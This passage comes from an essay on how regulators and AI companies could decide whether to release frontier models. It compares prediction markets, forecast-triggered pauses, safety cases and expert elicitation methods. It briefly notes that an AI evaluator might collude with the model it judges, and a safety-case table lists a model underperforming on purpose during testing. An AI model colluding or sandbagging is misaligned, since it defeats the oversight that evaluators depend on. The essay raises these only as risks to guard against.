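A good record may also be enough to justify trust in a number that comes without an explanation. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said that policymakers find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group recruited online. But he also mentioned weather forecasts, which have saved many lives. People leave town before a hurricane because the forecasts are usually right, though few of them could follow the forecaster's model.

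### Committing in advance

A limit set in advance is harder for a company to break if it is public. A board that wants to release a model can nearly always find support in a long safety report, but if it has promised not to release above 5% and the figure is 7%, it has to stop or publicly break its promise.

The February survey shows both the appeal and the drawback of a binding numerical rule. If Anthropic had promised to treat the threshold as crossed once a quarter of respondents thought the model had reached it or was within three months of doing so, the answers of 5 of the 16 respondents would have decided the question. Without a rule, Anthropic was free to go back to those five. Their misunderstandings seem to have been genuine, so the rule would probably have given the wrong answer.

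Advocates can accept that, because a mistaken alarm causes some delay, whereas a decision-maker with money at stake will tend to make mistakes in favour of release. A sensible rule could also allow for a badly worded question, for example by requiring everyone to be polled again with clearer wording.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for going further and using markets to compare the options themselves. In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each option.

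A regulator could open two markets on whether AI will cause a serious incident within a year, one that applies if a company releases its new model now and one that applies if it waits six months. When the regulator chooses an option, it cancels all trades in the other market and returns the money. If a contract that pays $1 if an incident occurs costs 6 cents in the release market and 2 cents in the waiting market, releasing now appears to add 4 percentage points of risk.

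Someone still has to decide how much risk a release is worth. Hanson would leave such questions of value to elected representatives, who would define a measure of success. He would then adopt whichever policy market prices indicate would score best on it. Anybody can trade, which is part of the appeal. A junior engineer who knows about a flaw can move the price by buying contracts, without having to convince a committee.

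### Abaluck's tripwire

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposes using AI systems' forecasts to trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would build several "evaluators" from different frontier models. Every frontier lab would have to give them read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would separately forecast specific dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the lab carried on as planned. If the forecast risk exceeded a set limit, the lab would have to pause development while human auditors investigated. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

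The questions would be as precise as market contracts. In Abaluck's example, evaluators assume that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 with general access before June 2028 and without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then give the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

The main attraction of a forecast is that it can warn of a dangerous ability before a model has shown it. A capability threshold applies only afterward, which may be too late. The evaluators would also have information that no outside panel could get.

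Abaluck would have the evaluators prove themselves against human forecasters on frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, before regulators relied on them. Superforecasters would supplement them until they reached the same level. FRI announced parity a month later, but on ordinary questions, and this scheme needs conditional ones ("if the lab releases the model, how likely is harm?"). Alexander says FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at those. The experts he consulted thought they were still behind top superforecasters in November.

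An evaluator might also collude with the model it judges, so Abaluck would use models from several sources and keep the labs from knowing which ones. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in a sealed environment and output only their probabilities and an explanatory record, which the regulator could review. The scheme would therefore keep reasons on file even though it is built around a numerical trigger.

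Abaluck doesn't set the limit, but says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. The formula for combining risks matters as much as the limit. One option in the proposal is to use the highest of the separate risks. If the limit is 5% and there are five independent risks of 4% each, the highest is below the limit, but the chance that at least one happens is 18.5%.

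A deeper problem with testing the alarms is that a forecast of harm from a release can be scored only if the release goes ahead, and releases are paused when the forecast exceeds the limit. After ten years, the regulator might know roughly how good the evaluators are at low probabilities and still not know whether any of the pauses was necessary. The frequent smaller events give some evidence on this, but only if skill at forecasting benchmark scores carries over to forecasting disasters.

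### A conditional price is not an effect

Decision markets and Abaluck's tripwire both rely on forecasts of what will happen if somebody does something. These forecasts can mislead because the fact that somebody acts can be evidence about other conditions that affect the outcome. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it. A forecaster would rightly say that the economy is more likely to be bad if they win, even if their winning does it no harm.

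With AI releases, this error can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe, with a 1% chance of serious harm, or dangerous, with a 10% chance. The company runs private tests, and traders expect it to release 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A released model is then safe with probability 0.9, so the release market should show 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If the board sees 1.9% and decides that it can skip the tests, releasing the model would carry a 5.5% risk, because the 1.9% figure depends on the company using the tests to decide whether to release.

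Random choice is the cleanest remedy. The regulator could announce that a lottery will pick the option in one case out of twenty, and that only trades in those cases will count. A model's safety has no influence on a lottery, so the price would be 5.5%, the true effect of releasing the model. But the regulator must follow the lottery, and no sane regulator would release a possibly catastrophic model by drawing lots. It could still randomise between tolerable options, such as giving a thousand vetted customers access now or in three months. Traders would also need larger stakes to make up for the nineteen cases in which they get their money back.

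Inside access also helps. If forecasters have seen everything the company has seen, they learn nothing new from its decision to release, and most of the bias disappears. This is a good argument for using Abaluck's evaluators rather than a public market. But Abaluck accepts that conditional forecasts are better at showing that some action is needed than at showing which one.

Another option is to spell out the background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but easy for an AI system to handle. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. FRI is preparing to test causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

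### Thin and manipulated markets

Prices are informative only if enough people trade. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on risks such as bank failures and measles outbreaks on the two big platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket. These markets drew $3.8 billion of trading, an average of about $1.3 million each. A market on one unreleased model would probably attract less, since hardly anyone outside the company would know enough to bet.

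A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. Suppose the true risk of an incident is 8%, the regulator blocks releases when the market price is above 5 cents, and the company wants to keep it at 4 cents. The company can offer to sell any number of contracts at 4 cents, each paying $1 if an incident occurs. If other traders spend $1 million, they get 25 million contracts worth 8 cents each on average. The company then expects to lose 4 cents per contract, or $1 million in total, which is a small expense for a major launch.

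Hanson replies that a manipulator is a trader who makes bad bets, and so attracts others who want to take the money. This is right when informed traders have plenty of capital and know they are being offered a bargain. In the example, $100 million of informed money would raise the company's expected loss to $100 million. A regulator could also bar the company from trading, or use the average price over several weeks instead of a single day's price.

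Abaluck suggests that labs could address thin trading by giving employees money that they must use in an internal market. The simplest solution, though, is to poll a panel instead, which requires no liquidity. In the tournament, well-combined polls were at least as accurate as markets.

### Extinction, and answers that come too late

A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to everyone, even someone certain of extinction, because no one will be around to collect. Its price will therefore stay near zero whatever traders believe, and a regulator who treated that price as a probability would make a serious mistake.

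Two people can bet on extinction if the sceptic pays the pessimist now and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. That may settle a dispute between people who trust each other, but it is a clumsy basis for a market. A more practical option is to forecast lesser events that would come first, such as thefts of model weights or small biological incidents. Traders can collect on these, and they are closer to what a release decision is usually about. They are a good guide to extinction risk only if somebody has a convincing argument for how such events would lead to extinction.

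Distant dates cause a similar problem. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth between 5 and 6 cents today, so a contract on an event in 2100 would be cheap even if the event were certain. A platform can fix this by paying interest on deposits, but few people will tie up money for 74 years to correct a price. Panels don't need deposits, but their members won't live to see their scores, so the threat of a bad score no longer motivates them.

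Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and other researchers proposed, is a substitute for that threat. An organiser forms two groups of skilled forecasters and asks each person to predict the other group's median. The organiser can score everyone within weeks, without waiting for the event. If the other group's median is 4%, someone who said 3% scores better than someone who said 9%. Forecasters who believe the other group will work hard and reason well have a motive to work hard and reason well too, because the truth is the most obvious answer for both groups to converge on.

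Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group will say. If a forecaster has studied a risk closely and puts it at 20%, but knows that most of the other group are sceptics who will say about 2%, she will get her best score by writing 2%. The method discourages carelessness, but it also penalises forecasters for reporting something that the others have missed. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing groups with varied views and giving both the same evidence. They can also test whether the method reduces accuracy on questions whose answers will become known, but these will mostly be about common events. For rare ones, Karger admitted in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

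## The case for requiring stated reasons

If forecasters cannot show that they are good at predicting rare disasters, a decision-maker has to ask what a forecast of one is based on. People who would require stated reasons want a written answer before a company releases a model or a regulator blocks one. They would accept a median forecast as part of that answer, as long as someone defends it.

### A probability without its evidence

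Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability has no authority of its own. If two strangers announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, any sensible listener would ask for their evidence. A gambler can take or leave a tip on a horse, but a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, especially if the restrictions burden some people much more than others. When the government relies on a forecast, only the forecaster can supply that explanation.

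They criticise estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic, and think all three fail for these estimates.

Induction means counting similar past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which doesn't matter much. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the similar cases. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

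Deduction means working out a probability from a theory. It helps with asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to the rare large ones and estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves subjective judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". FRI held a months-long tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. At the end, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, with no quantitative models behind them. AI researchers may also share a bias that pooling their forecasts can't remove, since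 people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to enter the field.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, so a good track record can't replace an explanation here as it can for weather forecasters. To show how poorly scores measure skill at forecasting rare events, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably who is better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

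These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the difference between them. Suppose they answer the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%. The better forecaster's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is then about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For 95% confidence, the number of questions needed is roughly:

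(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080

An organiser could find a thousand questions about minor security incidents, but not a thousand that resemble human extinction. The objection therefore holds for extinction, where Narayanan and Kapoor most want it to, but is weaker for the narrower harms that most release decisions are about. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, and do not object to companies using extinction forecasts privately.

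### What forecasters reply

Forecasters answer that decision-makers rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. A government that leaves AI alone because it considers the danger speculative is acting as though the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. This compares two probabilities, and readers might reasonably ask how large they are.

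Changes in a forecast can also be useful. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It jumped to 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. During those weeks, commentators were still publishing confident articles saying that Russia wouldn't invade. The crowd did well even though there was no obvious set of similar cases to count. But the forecasters had new evidence every day and learned the answer within three months, and nobody forecasting extinction has either advantage.

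Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about inflated estimates, because advocates use high numbers to justify restrictions. But in a release decision, a company often uses a low number to justify exposing the public to a risk. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own principle, the company owes the people who have to bear that risk its reasons for calling it "very low".

### What a crowd forecast leaves out

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI safety bill a 16% chance of becoming law because she thinks it has a 50% chance of getting through committee, then a 40% chance of passing a full vote, then an 80% chance of being signed. If she publishes these estimates along with the 16%, readers can raise the forecast to 32% themselves on the day the committee approves the bill, instead of having to wait for a new one.

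Some experienced forecasters complain that their field discards this kind of knowledge. Tournament organisers set dozens of questions because they need many outcomes to tell skill from luck. Contestants therefore do best by spending a little time on each question and avoiding large mistakes, and they get no credit for listing their sources. The organisers then publish a median, perhaps with comments of very mixed quality. These forecasters would prefer fewer questions and deeper research, with links to primary sources and a model whose assumptions readers can change.

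One objection to requiring reasons is that good rationales take a long time to write. A forecaster who spends a day writing one has a day less for other questions, and her estimate may be no better. Comparing bare numbers is also enough to find where two groups disagree, and so where an explanation would be most worth the time. And if officials ask for reasons because they don't trust forecasters, they may not trust pages of AI-written prose either.

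This is a good reply for a company that tracks fifty risks every week, but it is much weaker for a single decision about releasing a frontier model, where a few hundred hours of extra work is trivial.

### How a safety case works

Engineers in dangerous industries already have a format for stated reasons, called the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in Britain's nuclear power industry to 1965. A safety case must argue that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. In established practice, engineers begin the case while designing the system and revise it until they retire the system.

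The argument in a safety case starts with a broad claim, which the writer breaks into narrower sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. A good safety case also lists its *defeaters*, the engineering term for reasons to doubt any step of the argument.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to give cyberattackers serious help. They split attacks into familiar and new kinds. For familiar ones, they look at the easiest ways to cause serious harm, assuming that a model that can't help with those can't help with anything harder. In one example, the developer has to show that the model doesn't make an unskilled person attacking critical infrastructure as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

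Nobody can test that on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes exercises in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. A simplified version of the argument looks like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Threat research and outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
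| The exercises resemble real attacks | Expert opinion and trials with people of known skill | Testers picked exercises that the model does badly on |
| The cutoff score separates novices from apprentices | Scores of people working without the model | Volunteers try less hard than real attackers |
| The model stays below the cutoff | Test results and an independent review | The testers made errors |
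| The testers saw the best the model can do | Extra training, better tools and repeated attempts | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |
| The developer would notice a new kind of attack and withdraw the model in time | Monitoring and an emergency plan | The harm happens too quickly, or the developer doesn't want to lose the revenue |

The conclusion depends on every row. *Safety Cases* (2024), which describes this type of argument in general terms, adds that the model must remain incapable for as long as people use and modify it.

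### What a reader can do with the argument

Such an argument first lets a regulator find the step that is false. In 2023, models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they had begun to complete tasks that usually require ten years or more, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. A developer can't plausibly claim that such a model would stay below the apprentice cutoff, so the argument fails however good the monitoring plan is. If the regulator had only a panel's median, and it rose from 4% to 7%, the regulator would know that the panel was more worried but would have to guess why.

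The table's last column also shows which new facts should reopen the decision. If someone publishes a tool that doubles the model's score on the exercises, the earlier tests understated its abilities, and the developer should test it again. Even a sound argument from inability would soon be out of date, because models are improving quickly. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

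Forecasters can name facts that would change their minds, but on the largest questions those facts may not change their forecasts much. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people sceptical of AI catastrophe and people worried about it each spent 25 to 100 hours on their disagreement. They could summarise each other's arguments well, but one of the best questions they found, which will have an answer by 2030, would be expected to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. A safety case does better partly because it addresses a much narrower question.

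A third use of stated reasons is to choose a safeguard that addresses the cause of the risk. Suppose models A and B have the same median forecast, a 4% chance of contributing to a major attack within a year. For model A, theft of the model accounts for 3 percentage points and misuse by customers for 1. For model B, the split is reversed. Filters that stop half of all misuse by customers would cut B's risk to 2.5% but A's only to 3.5%, because thieves can remove the filters from a stolen copy.

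Sometimes the reasons for a decision change while the decision does not. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that four companies had begun to say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and to rely on safeguards. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra protections after it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

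The answer to "can we release it?" was still yes, but it now depended on different claims. In the version given by *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), one of these claims is that nobody will steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector who knows this will look hard at the company's security, whereas a series of yes votes alone would have given her no particular reason to do so.

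All of this assumes that the decision-maker understands the argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that tight deadlines and AI-written documents could leave a company with a fluent safety case that nobody there has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker show she can explain the argument, predict what follows from it and revise it when something changes, and that she record what she doesn't understand. They designed tests of this understanding for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

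### The shuttle's 1 in 100,000

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

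Evidence supported the higher figures. A safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that allowing for the faults of early designs and for extra care with parts and inspections might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

The managers offered no comparable calculation. NASA wrote in one document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

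A rough derivation can still be useful. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a flight, so this comes to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. A reader who disagrees with his guess can substitute another and redo the calculation.

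NASA's written arguments about the O-rings were bad. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If ordinary traffic cracks a bridge beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. Having to state a reason did not prevent the Challenger disaster, but it let Feynman show exactly where the officials had gone wrong.

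The investigation also produced a good argument for bare numbers. Feynman (1987) asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and listed the studies, checks and experience that NASA used to determine reliability. When Feynman pressed him, the manager first claimed 100% reliability, then settled on a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

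This poll took a few minutes and revealed a disagreement that was not visible in the official paperwork. A rule that accepted only stated reasons would have favoured the manager, unless somebody had checked the reasons.

### Seventy percent of the buses

Courts face a similar dispute about numbers. Suppose a bus injures someone, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A civil court only has to find the claim more likely than not, so it can rely on her. Now suppose there is no witness, but Blue Bus runs 70% of the buses in the area. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) point out in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* that courts typically refuse to find against the company in this case, although the chance of a mistake is 30% in both.

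Higher probabilities don't remove the discomfort. In another standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict him on that basis.

Enoch and colleagues start from sensitivity, which means that the evidence would probably have been different if the facts had been different. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 70% of the buses. Likewise, someone with one ticket in a million doesn't know that she has lost the lottery until she sees the results in a newspaper. This is true even if the chance of a misprint leaves her no more certain than the odds alone would in a bigger lottery.

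They then argue that courts shouldn't care about knowledge for its own sake, and that the better reason is practical. If a court would convict anyone who was in the yard, a prisoner gains nothing by staying out of the attack.

Others think the court should lower its estimate when a plaintiff brings only market shares, because the plaintiff may not have looked for better evidence. This explains the bus case fairly well, but not the prison case, where there is no more evidence to find. Another objection is that the statistics depend on an arbitrary choice of group. Blue Bus might run 70% of the buses in the town but 20% of those on the street where the accident happened. But a court also has to choose a group when it judges how reliable a witness is, such as witnesses who give detailed descriptions or witnesses who seem nervous.

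Some philosophers would give up the intuition instead. Eyewitnesses are often wrong. A DNA match from a database search is largely statistical evidence, and American appeal courts have upheld convictions based almost entirely on one. The philosopher Lewis Ross rejects blanket criticism of bare statistics and thinks we should reconsider our reaction to the bus case.

Even someone who shares that reaction need not apply it to AI. Enoch and colleagues accept that a deli's bad record is a good enough reason to avoid its sandwiches, whatever we know about today's. A verdict holds somebody responsible for a past act, whereas a pause is a precaution. If *p* is the probability that a release would cause some harm, *H* is the cost of that harm and *D* is the cost of an unnecessary pause, pausing is worthwhile when:

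*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the pause, the regulator should pause the model whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. This means the regulator should sometimes pause a model that nobody knows to be dangerous.

Sensitivity matters more when a company is asking for permission. Suppose it argues that its next release probably won't cause a catastrophe because its last fifty didn't. It could make this argument however dangerous the new model was. NASA's officials reasoned the same way when they took earlier successful flights as evidence that the O-rings were safe. But competent tests of the new model would probably have come out differently if it had been dangerous.

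The median of a panel that had studied those tests would too, so the bus case is no objection to aggregates in general. But a 2% estimate from that panel looks the same as a 2% estimate from people who merely counted past releases. A regulator will have to ask for reasons to know which one she has been given.

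## The case for collecting estimates and reasons together

The simplest way to find out why someone gave a 2% estimate is to ask for their reasons at the same time. Once a regulator has persuaded thirty specialists to spend a week studying a model, each can give a number in minutes and write a page of reasons in an hour or two, which adds little to the work they have already done.

She can also use the estimates and reasons to find faults in each other. Feynman's poll revealed a disagreement that NASA's written arguments had hidden, and Anthropic's follow-up found misunderstandings that didn't show in its survey count. She can score the specialists' estimates on questions that will soon have answers, and at least check their arguments when no answer will come in time.

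The order of collection matters, though. If the specialists talk before they write anything down, a senior or confident colleague may sway the rest, and the regulator will get thirty estimates that mostly reflect one person's opinion. If they never talk, nobody will notice if one of them misread the question. The usual solution is to collect private estimates, let the group see one another's reasons, and then collect private estimates again.

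### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force, developed this procedure in the 1950s and named it Delphi. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. Seven specialists took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. They answered a series of questionnaires without discussing the problem with one another. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the end, the highest answer was about twice the lowest.

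Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, set out a version with four questionnaires:

1. Each specialist gives an estimate.
2. The organiser reports the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Anyone outside it must either revise their estimate or defend it.
3. The organiser passes on these defences without names. The specialists criticise them and may revise their estimates.
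4. The organiser passes on the criticisms, and everyone gives a final estimate. The median becomes the group's answer.

Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds and harder for them to defer to a famous name. But a panel can agree without being accurate. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that answers usually drew much closer together from round to round. The four-questionnaire version gives specialists a poor reason to converge, because one far from the median has to write a defence and one near it does not. Anyone short of time can save an hour by moving to the middle. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up had a similar flaw.

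RAND itself later published a harsh review of the method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. (Experimenters have since tested directly whether exchanging reasons makes the estimates more accurate.)

### A version that doesn't seek agreement

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method that grew out of Australian work on biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

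The experts first investigate the question alone. If the answer is a quantity, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, and then says how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Giving the extremes first makes people consider unusual outcomes before they settle on a best guess. If the answer is the probability of a single event, the organiser doesn't ask how sure the experts are of their range, because people struggle to say how sure they are of a probability.

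The organiser has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 attacks a year, with a range of 10 to 50, and she is 60% sure the true number is in that range. To get a rough 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, or about 1.33. The new range runs from 20 − 10 × 1.33 to 20 + 30 × 1.33, or about 7 to 60.

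The experts then see the group's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They try to find out where they understood the question differently, share evidence and test one another's reasoning, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these with a formula. In a case study reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that the pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals.

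If Anthropic had used IDEA in February, all sixteen respondents would have discussed what the threshold meant and then answered again in private. METR would have had no one-sided follow-up to object to. The main difficulty is that IDEA is slow. Hemming and Burgman allow two to six weeks for a set of 20 to 30 questions, after at least two weeks of preparation, whereas OpenAI announced its August finding about Astra after a few days of tests. A company would need to have the questions written and the experts on call before it finished training the model.

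### Test questions, technical bases and traceable accounts

Organisers also have to decide how much each expert's view should count. Three well-established procedures differ in how they do this and in what they record.

The mathematician Roger Cooke lets the experts' results decide. In his method, the organiser includes test questions from the same field, to which she knows the answers and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, and should think that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below them. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert can expect the truth to be below her low figure once, between the low and middle figures nine times, between the middle and high figures nine times, and above the high figure once. Cooke measures how far she is from this pattern with:

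*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ are the expected shares (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and *s*ᵢ are her actual shares. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For *N* questions, the organiser finds it by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

If the truth falls outside an expert's range 6 times out of 20, three times on each side, and the rest divide evenly, her score is about 0.10. If it falls outside 12 times, six on each side, her score is about one in a million. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so nobody can do well by giving enormous ranges. An expert whose ranges missed 12 times would have almost no influence, however eminent she was.

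Glaciologists have used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For AI, the test questions could cover recent break-ins or the unpublished scores of a new model. Organisers can also record the experts' reasons, but these don't affect the weights. Skill on the test questions may not carry over to forecasting a disaster that has never happened.

Engineers who assess earthquake risk at American nuclear plants put more weight on the argument. In the 1980s, two large studies of plants in the central and eastern United States produced very different estimates. A committee working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others concluded in 1997 that much of the gap came from how the studies had collected and combined judgements. Under the procedure it recommended, experts argue for rival theories in workshops. Evaluators, who must set aside any theory of their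 own, then judge how much support each theory has. They build a tree of alternative models, weight each branch, and document the technical basis for each weight. A review panel follows the work and can challenge the evidence and the process.

Suppose one model of ground shaking gives a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that shaking will exceed a plant's design limit, and another gives 6 in 10,000. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined figure is 2.5 in 10,000. If a reviewer shows that the second model should get a weight of only 0.1, the combined figure falls to 1.5 in 10,000. The evaluators have to explain what evidence supports the 0.3, and it isn't enough to say that three experts in ten preferred that model.

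The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to agree on findings in words. They rate their confidence by the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees, and where they can, they add a likelihood phrase with a fixed meaning. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. They also write a *traceable account* of how they got from the evidence to the rating. This works for thousands of findings, but the phrases are too coarse for many release decisions. A company that has promised to stop at 5% can't tell from "very unlikely" whether it has to stop.

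The earthquake procedure is probably the best template for a decision about an AI threshold, where there is little evidence and most of the disagreement is about how to interpret it. But a full study can take years, and a frontier model is out of date within months, so an AI company would need a much faster version. It could add some of Cooke's test questions with little extra work.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

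The French non-profit SaferAI has applied IDEA to AI risk. In December 2025 it published nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possible scenarios, so SaferAI worked with four cybersecurity experts to choose nine. In one of them, a criminal group attacks smaller companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A separate panel of nine experts then estimated AI's effect in that scenario.

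The model multiplies attackers, attempts, success rate and damage, as in the earlier example, but calculates the success rate from the separate steps of an attack. SaferAI first estimated these factors without AI, mainly from past incidents, and had a specialist review them. To test whether such reviews work, it secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with their rationales. Murray and colleagues report that the reviewer objected to all three. A test of one reviewer is very little evidence, but any organiser could run the same check on its own experts.

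To account for AI, SaferAI used benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for testing models, including Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises. The experts might have to imagine a model that reliably solves a given exercise and everything easier but usually fails at anything harder, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with this model could write the malware it needs. Repeating the question for about five exercises of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark score to risk. When a company tests a new model, it can look up the estimated risk on this curve without consulting the experts again.

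The nine experts gave best guesses, ranges and reasons, discussed them, and then estimated again. Superforecasters questioned the experts' reasons during the discussion. SaferAI supplied background figures before the first estimates, although Hemming and Burgman advise holding them back until the discussion, because people anchor on them. SaferAI says a single scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

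A computer then simulates the risk thousands of times. In each run, it picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This keeps each expert's answers together, because averaging each factor separately can produce a result that no expert believes. Suppose Clara expects AI to bring in many clumsy attackers, who make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 1% of the time, while David expects a few skilled ones, who make 100 attempts and succeed 10% of the time. Both expect 10 successful attacks a year. If the organiser averages each factor separately, the result is 550 attempts with a 5.5% success rate, or about 30 successful attacks.

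If expected damage is above $1 billion in 90% of the runs, SaferAI can say it is 90% confident that a model with this benchmark score would raise expected annual damage above that sum. A regulator can compare this with a risk threshold. The 90% describes the experts' uncertainty about the average year, not the chance that next year's damage will exceed $1 billion, since any single year may be unusually good or bad.

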